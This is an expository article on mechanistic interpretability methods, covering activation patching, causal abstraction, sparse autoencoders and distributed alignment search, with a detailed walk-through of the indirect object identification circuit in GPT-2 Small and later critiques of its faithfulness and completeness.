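# How intermediate variables in language model circuits are found, tested and interpreted

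## Circuits, internal variables and the tools used to test them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside such a network to work out how it computes those probabilities. Much of this research concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that together carry out one task. For example, GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It could do this by finding the name that occurs twice and then giving the other one. If the model does something like this, it should compute a quantity from the sentence that represents the repeated name, and use that quantity to produce the answer. Such a quantity is called an intermediate variable.

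Researchers can read and overwrite every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Anyone who has the weights therefore already has all the low-level causal facts, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But GPT-2 Small has about 117 million weights, and a list of multiplications explains very little to a human reader. Researchers hope that a short description in terms of a few variables is also true of the network, and they need special tools to test whether it is.

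### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer of the model has several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), and every head and MLP adds a vector to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

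Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds to it stays there unless a later component cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the resulting proposition that components can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

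An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ its output is

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine where the head looks. To get them, the head multiplies the stream at position $i$ by one matrix (giving a "query") and the stream at each position up to $i$ by another (giving "keys"), takes the dot products and passes them through a softmax so that they sum to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads at those positions and what it writes at position $i$. The two jobs are separable. A head at the end of the example sentence might put most of its weight on "Mary" because of its query and key matrices, and copy the name forward because of the other two.

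An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. An MLP can therefore combine information already present at a position, but only attention can bring in information from other positions.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, the logits are also a sum, with one term per component, if a rescaling step is held constant. Multiplying one head's output by the final matrix therefore shows how much that head directly raises the logit for "Mary". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this measurement direct logit attribution. It misses the head's effects through later components, and measuring those requires an intervention.

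### Circuits, variables and mere correlates

A model can be represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in that graph. Researchers usually want the set to account for the model's behaviour on a task, but they seldom claim that it is the smallest set that does.

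A diagram of heads and arrows doesn't show what passes along the arrows. Causal models provide terms for describing it. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. In the acyclic models relevant here, input variables depend on no other variables in the model, output variables affect no others, and the rest are intermediate. An intermediate variable must therefore be affected by the input and affect the output.

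Only the first of these can be checked by reading. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's activations (its internal values on a given input). A probe can succeed on a quantity that the model never uses. Imagine a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ by means of three hidden units:

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a,\qquad h_3=b+c,\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+h_2+h_3 .$$

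A probe on $h_1$ recovers $a+b$ perfectly, but the output gives $h_1$ a weight of zero, so the network would add just as well without it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small adding network with the same property. We should expect language models, which have hundreds of dimensions at every position and perform many more computations, to also contain information that a probe can recover but the output doesn't use.

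### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest way to test whether a component matters is to remove its output and see how the model's performance changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros and lets the rest of the model run. But zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head always adds roughly the same constant vector, later components may depend on that constant, and deleting it can do damage unrelated to the task. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for interpreting models that score answers, classes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction, meaning that it creates activations no ordinary input would produce. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant part. This is somewhat better, but the average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a unit that is +1 on half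 of all inputs and −1 on the other half.

Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from a real run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as an MLP's output, with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the MLP's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the swap for each component shows which ones carry this information. The component produces each patched value on some real input, but the mixture of Louvre and Colosseum activations may be a state that no single prompt would produce.

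Patching uses two prompts, a "clean" one that produces the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" one that does not, and it can run in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can find different components, using the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. Real transformers contain both arrangements,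 since some heads depend on earlier heads and some act as backups for others. Denoising a late component also restores the effects of everything upstream that fed into it, so that component can restore the behaviour alone without being the only part that matters. Path patching, which changes only the connection between two chosen components, can identify some of these dependencies.

A patch tests only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but not any component that represents "the answer is a country", because its value is the same in both runs. The choice of counterfactual (the second input) therefore determines what the patch tests, and the sentence about Mary and John has several possible counterfactuals.

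| Names in the sentence | Repeated name | Where it first stood | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | Mary | (original) |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | John | name and position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | John | name only |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | Mary | position only |

A head that tracks only the position of the repeated name would react to the second and fourth sentences but not to the third. Someone who tested only the second sentence couldn't distinguish it from a head that tracks the name. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a different problem from producing the right name.

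### Logit difference and faithfulness

To say how much a patch changed, one needs a number. The standard choice in this line of work is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$m=\text{logit}(\text{Mary})-\text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{3}$. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so the measure excludes the effect of parts of the model that only make names in general more likely. Components' contributions to the logit difference also add up roughly linearly, while their effects on probability do not. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

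The choice of metric can change a researcher's conclusions. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL for *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the last token of the subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Logit difference can also be misleading, because the wrong answer usually has a high logit in a corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model lowers that logit and looks like an improvement. Researchers can detect this by checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

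Logit difference also gives a score for a whole circuit. To run a circuit alone, researchers keep its components intact and ablate or patch everything else. Faithfulness then compares the circuit $C$ with the full network $N$ and with the "empty" circuit $\varnothing$, in which nothing is intact:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.5, faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.86. Some papers instead subtract the circuit's logit difference from the model's and report the result. Faithfulness can exceed 1, but this is no better than a score of 1. Some heads consistently lower the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

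### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A circuit can be perfectly faithful even if nobody knows what its parts compute. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about what they compute. Researchers express the hypothesis as a small causal model, then test whether interventions on this model correctly predict the effects of matching interventions on the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$, and that a particular group of hidden units, $L$, holds $S$. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, the source gives $S=9$. Setting $S$ to 9 on the base input, where it would normally be 3, changes the causal model's output to 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same swap in the network, researchers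 save the activations of $L$ from the source run and paste them into the base run. An interchange intervention pairs this patch with the causal model's prediction. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect. An output of 15 would suggest that $L$ holds the whole sum, and 9 that it holds only $c$.

This pair of inputs cannot show which two numbers the network adds first, however, because each source number is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of the three gives 12. A network that computed $b+c$ first and stored it in $L$ would also pass, with 1 + 11. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which gives a different result for each order: 14 if the network adds $a$ and $b$ first, 12 for $b$ and $c$, and 13 for $a$ and $c$.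 *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies three-number sums in GPT-2 Small, using a separate causal model for each pair that the network might add first, along with models in which it has added nothing yet or everything already.

A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers make many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's. If each input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. A network that matches the causal model on 870,000 of those pairs has an IIA of 87%. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy.

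A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and poor IIA. The network above that gave $h_1$ a weight of zero adds flawlessly, but swapping $h_1$ never changes its output. If we test the hypothesis that $h_1$ is $S$, the prediction is therefore correct only when base and source happen to have the same value of $a+b$, which is true of 6.7% of pairs. So even a location with no role can score above zero. When the answer is yes or no, such a location may score around 50%, and an IIA of 60% would then be unimpressive. An IIA of 100% means that the causal model correctly describes the network under the interventions tried, which may be a narrow set.

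### Directions, features and sparse autoencoders

So far each quantity has had its own hidden units, but this is rare in language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is no reason even to expect individual coordinates to represent separate quantities. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

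The linear representation hypothesis proposes that models encode variables along directions (or in subspaces of a few dimensions). Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes $p$ along (0.6, 0.8) and $q$ along (−0.8, 0.6). Its coordinates are then $0.6p-0.8q$ and $0.8p+0.6q$. Patching the first coordinate transfers a bit of both variables and the whole of neither. Patching along the direction $u=(0.6,0.8)$ transfers $p$ and leaves $q$ alone:

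$$x_{\text{patched}}=x-(x\cdot u)\,u+(x_{\text{source}}\cdot u)\,u .$$

Superposition is a second reason to look beyond single neurons. When a model has to represent more things than it has dimensions, it can use overlapping directions, as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers have produced superposition on purpose in toy models. It is less clear whether directions are always enough. Geiger and colleagues consider the linear representation hypothesis too restrictive as a foundation, and cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as variables that no linear method would isolate.

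How does one find the right directions? If there is a hypothesis about the variable, distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn by gradient descent the subspace whose patching fits it best. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no hypothesis. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form that Ferrando and colleagues set out, the encoder first computes a strength for each feature $i$:

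$$f_i=\text{ReLU}\big((z-b_{\text{dec}})\cdot e_i+b_i\big),$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's learned weights and offset, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is an offset shared by all features, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The reconstruction is a sum of dictionary directions $d_i$, most of them with strength zero, and whatever it misses is the SAE error $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat z=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad z=\hat z+\varepsilon .$$

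Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises error. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most features to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A small example has $z=(2.7,\,0.8)$ and three features in this two-dimensional space, with $b_{\text{dec}}=0$ and every $b_i=-0.1$.

| Feature | Encoder weights $e_i$ | Strength $f_i$ | Direction $d_i$ | Contribution $f_i d_i$ |
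|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2.0 | (1, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.54, 0.72) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.54, 0.72), which leaves an error of (0.16, 0.08). With $\alpha=0.2$, the loss is 0.032 + 0.58 = 0.612. Strengths of 2.1 and 1.0 would have reproduced $z$ exactly, at a loss of 0.62. The inexact reconstruction has a lower loss because its smaller strengths reduce the penalty by more than the error adds. This bias toward smaller strengths is called shrinkage, and several later SAE designs aim to remove it.

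Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements from 2024 in which the error made up 1–15% of an activation's variance in real models, and others in which it disturbed the model's predictions much more than random noise did. An analysis that looks only at the features may therefore leave out something the model uses. The training loss also doesn't take into account any task, or what later layers do with the activation. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, class SAEs as a correlational method that supplies candidates to test with interventions.

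### Where a variable is, whether the model uses it and what it represents

These questions call for different evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. A probe can show where a quantity is readable, as with $a+b$ in $h_1$, even if the model doesn't use it there. Patching tests whether the model uses it. Suppose that patching a direction in GPT-2 Small changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The direction affects the answer, but it could represent the repeated name, the position where that name first appeared, or the answer itself. If the counterfactual changes all three together, the result fits each reading equally well. Telling them apart requires counterfactuals that change one and hold another fixed. A feature's label, which usually comes from looking at the texts where the feature is strong, needs to be tested the same way.

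## How the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small was found

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small completes it and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. The researchers worked backward from the output by hand, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

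### The task and its templates

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the first clause of a sentence names two people. The second clause names one of them again, the subject (S), who gives something to the other, the indirect object (IO). The model has to predict the indirect object's name. The four token positions that matter are S1 and S2, the first and second occurrences of the subject's name; IO, the only occurrence of the other name; and END, the last token ("to"), where the model makes its prediction.

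The researchers wrote 15 templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects, all one token long. Each template comes in two orders, ABBA ("Mary and John … John … Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary … John … Mary"), where A is the indirect object and B the subject. A model that always copied the first name would be right only on the ABBA sentences. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

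For comparison, the researchers filled the same templates with three unrelated names. These ABC sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output over ABC sentences from the same template. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats one.

### Path patching

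Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream of it, so a head may appear to act directly on the answer when it only feeds another head that does. Path patching measures the direct connection from one sender head to a chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or an input to a later head. For example, the sender can be head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) and the receiver can be the query of head 9.9, the vector that determines where 9.9 attends.

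1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the matching ABC sentence, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give 8.6 its output from the ABC run and freeze every other head at its output from the first IOI run. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run. Since the other heads are frozen, the change in 8.6 can have reached it only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
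4. Run the IOI sentence once more with a single alteration: 9.9 uses the recorded query. Everything after it recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model, and average over a few hundred sentence pairs.

A large drop means that head 8.6 passes information to head 9.9 that the ABC sentence lacks. Because the method counts MLPs as part of the direct path, the circuit it finds contains only attention heads. The MLPs still matter, since knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work.

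### Tracing back from the output

The first round of path patching took the logits as receiver. Patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) caused large drops. From END, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO token, and they seemed to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the model's final matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

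To find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, the researchers next patched paths into the name movers' queries. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence these queries and attend from END to S2. When the researchers patched all four paths together, the name movers shifted attention from IO to S1. So the four heads normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

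The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, but the token "John" alone doesn't show that it is a repetition, so earlier heads must have written that information at S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two kinds of earlier heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from S2 back to S1. Induction heads attend from S2 to the token just after S1, which they can do because previous-token heads have already marked that token as the one following "John". The two previous-token heads also had the highest scores for attending to the preceding token on sequences of random tokens, which suggests that they do this in general.

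| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | marks the token that follows the name |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | registers the repetition and where S1 stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | same, by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turns the name movers away from the subject |
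| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lowers that name's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies | supports the answer when name movers are missing |

### The algorithm and its two variables

This led Wang and colleagues to infer a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Discarding a name requires an intermediate variable, and the S-inhibition heads are the obvious place to look for it. Their output could steer the name movers through either or both of two signals: a token signal, which would identify the repeated name ("avoid John"), and a position signal, which would identify where that name first appeared ("avoid the second name"), whatever name is there.

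To separate the position signal from the token signal, the researchers used counterfactual sentences like those in the previous section's table, which invert the position, the name or both. They also made sentences with random names, in which the token signal is irrelevant. They then patched the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from each kind of sentence into the original run and measured the logit difference.

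| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the token signal inverted, the model still prefers the right name, by half the usual margin. With only the position signal inverted, it prefers the wrong one. The six numbers are close to a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

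where each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The average error is 7% of the baseline. So both variables are real in the sense that matters here, since changing either one changes the answer, and position counts for more than twice as much.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with activations from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place did less than 8% as much.

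It remained unclear exactly what the position signal represents. Wang and colleagues expected it to represent mostly the distance between S1 and S2. When they lengthened the start of the sentences, which shifts every name without changing that distance, the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). This is evidence against absolute position, but it doesn't show whether the signal represents distance or order, such as "first name" or "second name", because a longer opening changes neither. Later work used sparse autoencoders to study that question.

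### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The average logit difference is $F(M)$ for the whole model and $F(C)$ when every head outside the circuit $C$ is knocked out. The circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's 3.56, which is why the circuit is often said to recover 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass that test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and needs only one of them. Either one alone is perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring that circuit and model also behave alike when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

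$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $C$ is one of the twin sub-circuits and $K$ is all of it, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with the other twin, and the score is large.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets $K$, so the researchers could test only a sample of them. Random sets and sets made up of a single class of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to raise the score, found sets that scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and nobody could say what the heads had in common. The circuit is therefore incomplete in a way that its description does not explain.

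Minimality works in the other direction and asks whether each head $v$ earns its place. There should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

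The same paper shows that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, was more faithful than the full circuit, differing from the model by only 0.1. Removing whole classes of heads showed that it was also much less complete.

The 87% figure also depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the method and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. When they ablated individual connections rather than whole heads, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were higher for BABA sentences than for ABBA ones. They also varied widely between prompts, so the average hides many sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree.

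*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests, and the IOI circuit failed all three strict ones. The circuit did not match the full model closely enough for each to outscore the other equally often. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model still carried information about the task. The circuit also contained connections that mattered no more than randomly added ones. These tests are demanding, and the published circuits in the study were still far from being random parts of the network. We should read the 26 heads as a good partial account of the average case.

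### Backup heads and redundant causes

One source of the incompleteness is well understood. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to the subject. The researchers guessed that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this.

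Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that the backup heads are an instance of a general weakness in ablation. Ablation relies on a counterfactual definition of causation, in which a component is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Philosophers have long known that this definition fails in cases of overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the effect. For example, suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks arrive together and break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the definition counts neither throw as a cause. The same problem could arise in a network wherever a response levels off. If a unit computes $\min(A_1+A_2,\,1)$ and both inputs are 1, deleting either leaves the output at 1, so a search that ablates one component at a time would discard both.

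If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had she missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classifies the backup heads as an example of it. The backups contribute little while the name movers are active, so an experimenter discovers them only by removing the name movers first. Preemption is easier to deal with than overdetermination, where both rocks land together, because the experimenter can find the first cause and remove it. In overdetermination, nothing indicates which pair of components to ablate, and trying every combination is impossible in a sizable model.

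Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a tractable search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would miss the same kinds every time. Researchers also normally keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can miss two redundant components even if each should still show a small effect. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push the same way usually add up, and then ablation finds each component.

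*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the distortion can be in the IOI circuit by patching name mover 9.9 in both directions. Restoring its normal output during an ABC run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it during an IOI run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which put it twelfth. The common practice of ranking heads by the damage done when they are corrupted would therefore badly underrate the circuit's strongest head.

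In the same experiments, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were removed. They seem to be ordinary contributors that the first search missed, rather than heads that become active only when the name movers are gone. Other backup heads did change when the name movers were removed. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effect of 11.2 on the right answer went from negative (−0.36) to positive (+0.24).

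Even those changes may come from heads that were already active. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that such heads are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and have less to oppose once it is gone. They tested this by weakening the signal in steps. The response of a reserve that switches on should stay level and then jump, while a counterweight's should change in a straight line. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The idea fits a head like 11.2 well but explains less about 10.10, which hardly responds.

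To find missed causes, Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as removing them, which in patching terms means denoising as well as noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a search method that runs both and compares the results. A connection found only by denoising belongs to a redundant set, and they report that such sets typically link backup routes for the same function.

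In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness, measured with the name movers removed, from 0.47 to 0.24. Researchers must specify which heads to remove first, so the method helps with preemption but not with the harder case of two simultaneous causes.

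### Sentences in which both names repeat

If the model discards every name that occurs twice, as the inferred algorithm does, it should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. An extra mention of John did not hurt performance, so the drop came from repeating Mary and not from the added length. The model therefore had the predicted weakness, but it was still right about three times in four, even though the algorithm would have no name left to output.

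Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on sentences that repeat both names. With Mary mentioned twice, the logit difference was 2.12 for the whole model and 2.72 for the circuit. With three mentions, it was 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit. The circuit did better because isolating it blocks the routes by which the second "Mary" would reach the duplicate-token heads. Those heads can then detect only John's repetition, so the experiment itself steers the circuit to the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", without adding any heads, the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, about 77% of the model's. In the whole model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, while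 heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mostly to John.

An informal test from August 2026 put the second mention of "Mary" in a place name to make it incidental. It used 128 matched pairs of prompts, in which John and Mary go either to "Mary Park" or to somewhere like "Cedar Park" before John gives the drink. Accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, and the logit difference fell by 0.23 on average. The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" by putting more than half of their attention on the first one, compared with almost none in the control prompts. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2. The test didn't use patching, so we can't tell which of these heads produced the result, and "Mary" in a park's name may differ from "Mary" as a person in other ways that matter.

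Still, it narrows the range of cases in which the stated algorithm applies. The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" describes the model's behavior when exactly one name repeats, as in all of the original templates. When both names repeat, the model can detect that a name is repeated without suppressing it, and the outcome seems to depend on which repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to from END. Wang and colleagues had been unable to explain those heads' attention patterns.

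## Does a direction that changes the answer carry the model's own variable?

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the position signal by replacing the whole output of the S-inhibition heads. That output is a vector of 768 numbers, but the position signal may need only two values, one for "the repeated name came first" and one for "the repeated name came second", which a single direction can encode. Finding that direction would reduce the variable to one number that the S-inhibition heads write and the name movers read. Researchers usually search for the direction whose patching best produces the expected change in the answer. But a patch can change the answer by a route that the model never uses in an ordinary run, and researchers disagree about what a successful search proves.

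### How distributed alignment search works

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, described a tiny network on which this fails. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2,\qquad y=h_1+h_2-1.8 .$$

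A positive $y$ means "true", and $y$ is positive only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second. The base is (0, 1), with hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), with hidden values (0.60, 1.28). If the hypothesis is right, copying $h_1$ from the source into the base should change the answer to "true". Instead, it gives $y$ = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

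The test fails only because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the hidden vector back, its coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the original rotation gives a hidden vector of (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is "true", as predicted.

Here the right rotation is obvious from the weights. When it isn't, DAS can learn it. For a given base and source, DAS works as follows.

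1. Run the network on both inputs and save the activation at a chosen layer and position, $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{source}}$.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the rest of the network compute its output.

If $P$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the patched activation is

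$$n_{\text{patched}}=R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,n_{\text{base}}+P\,R\,n_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The causal model determines what the output should be after the swap. The training loss is the cross-entropy between that answer and the network's output, summed over many pairs, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers still have to choose the layer, the position and the subspace size $k$, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant called Boundless DAS that learns $k$ as well.

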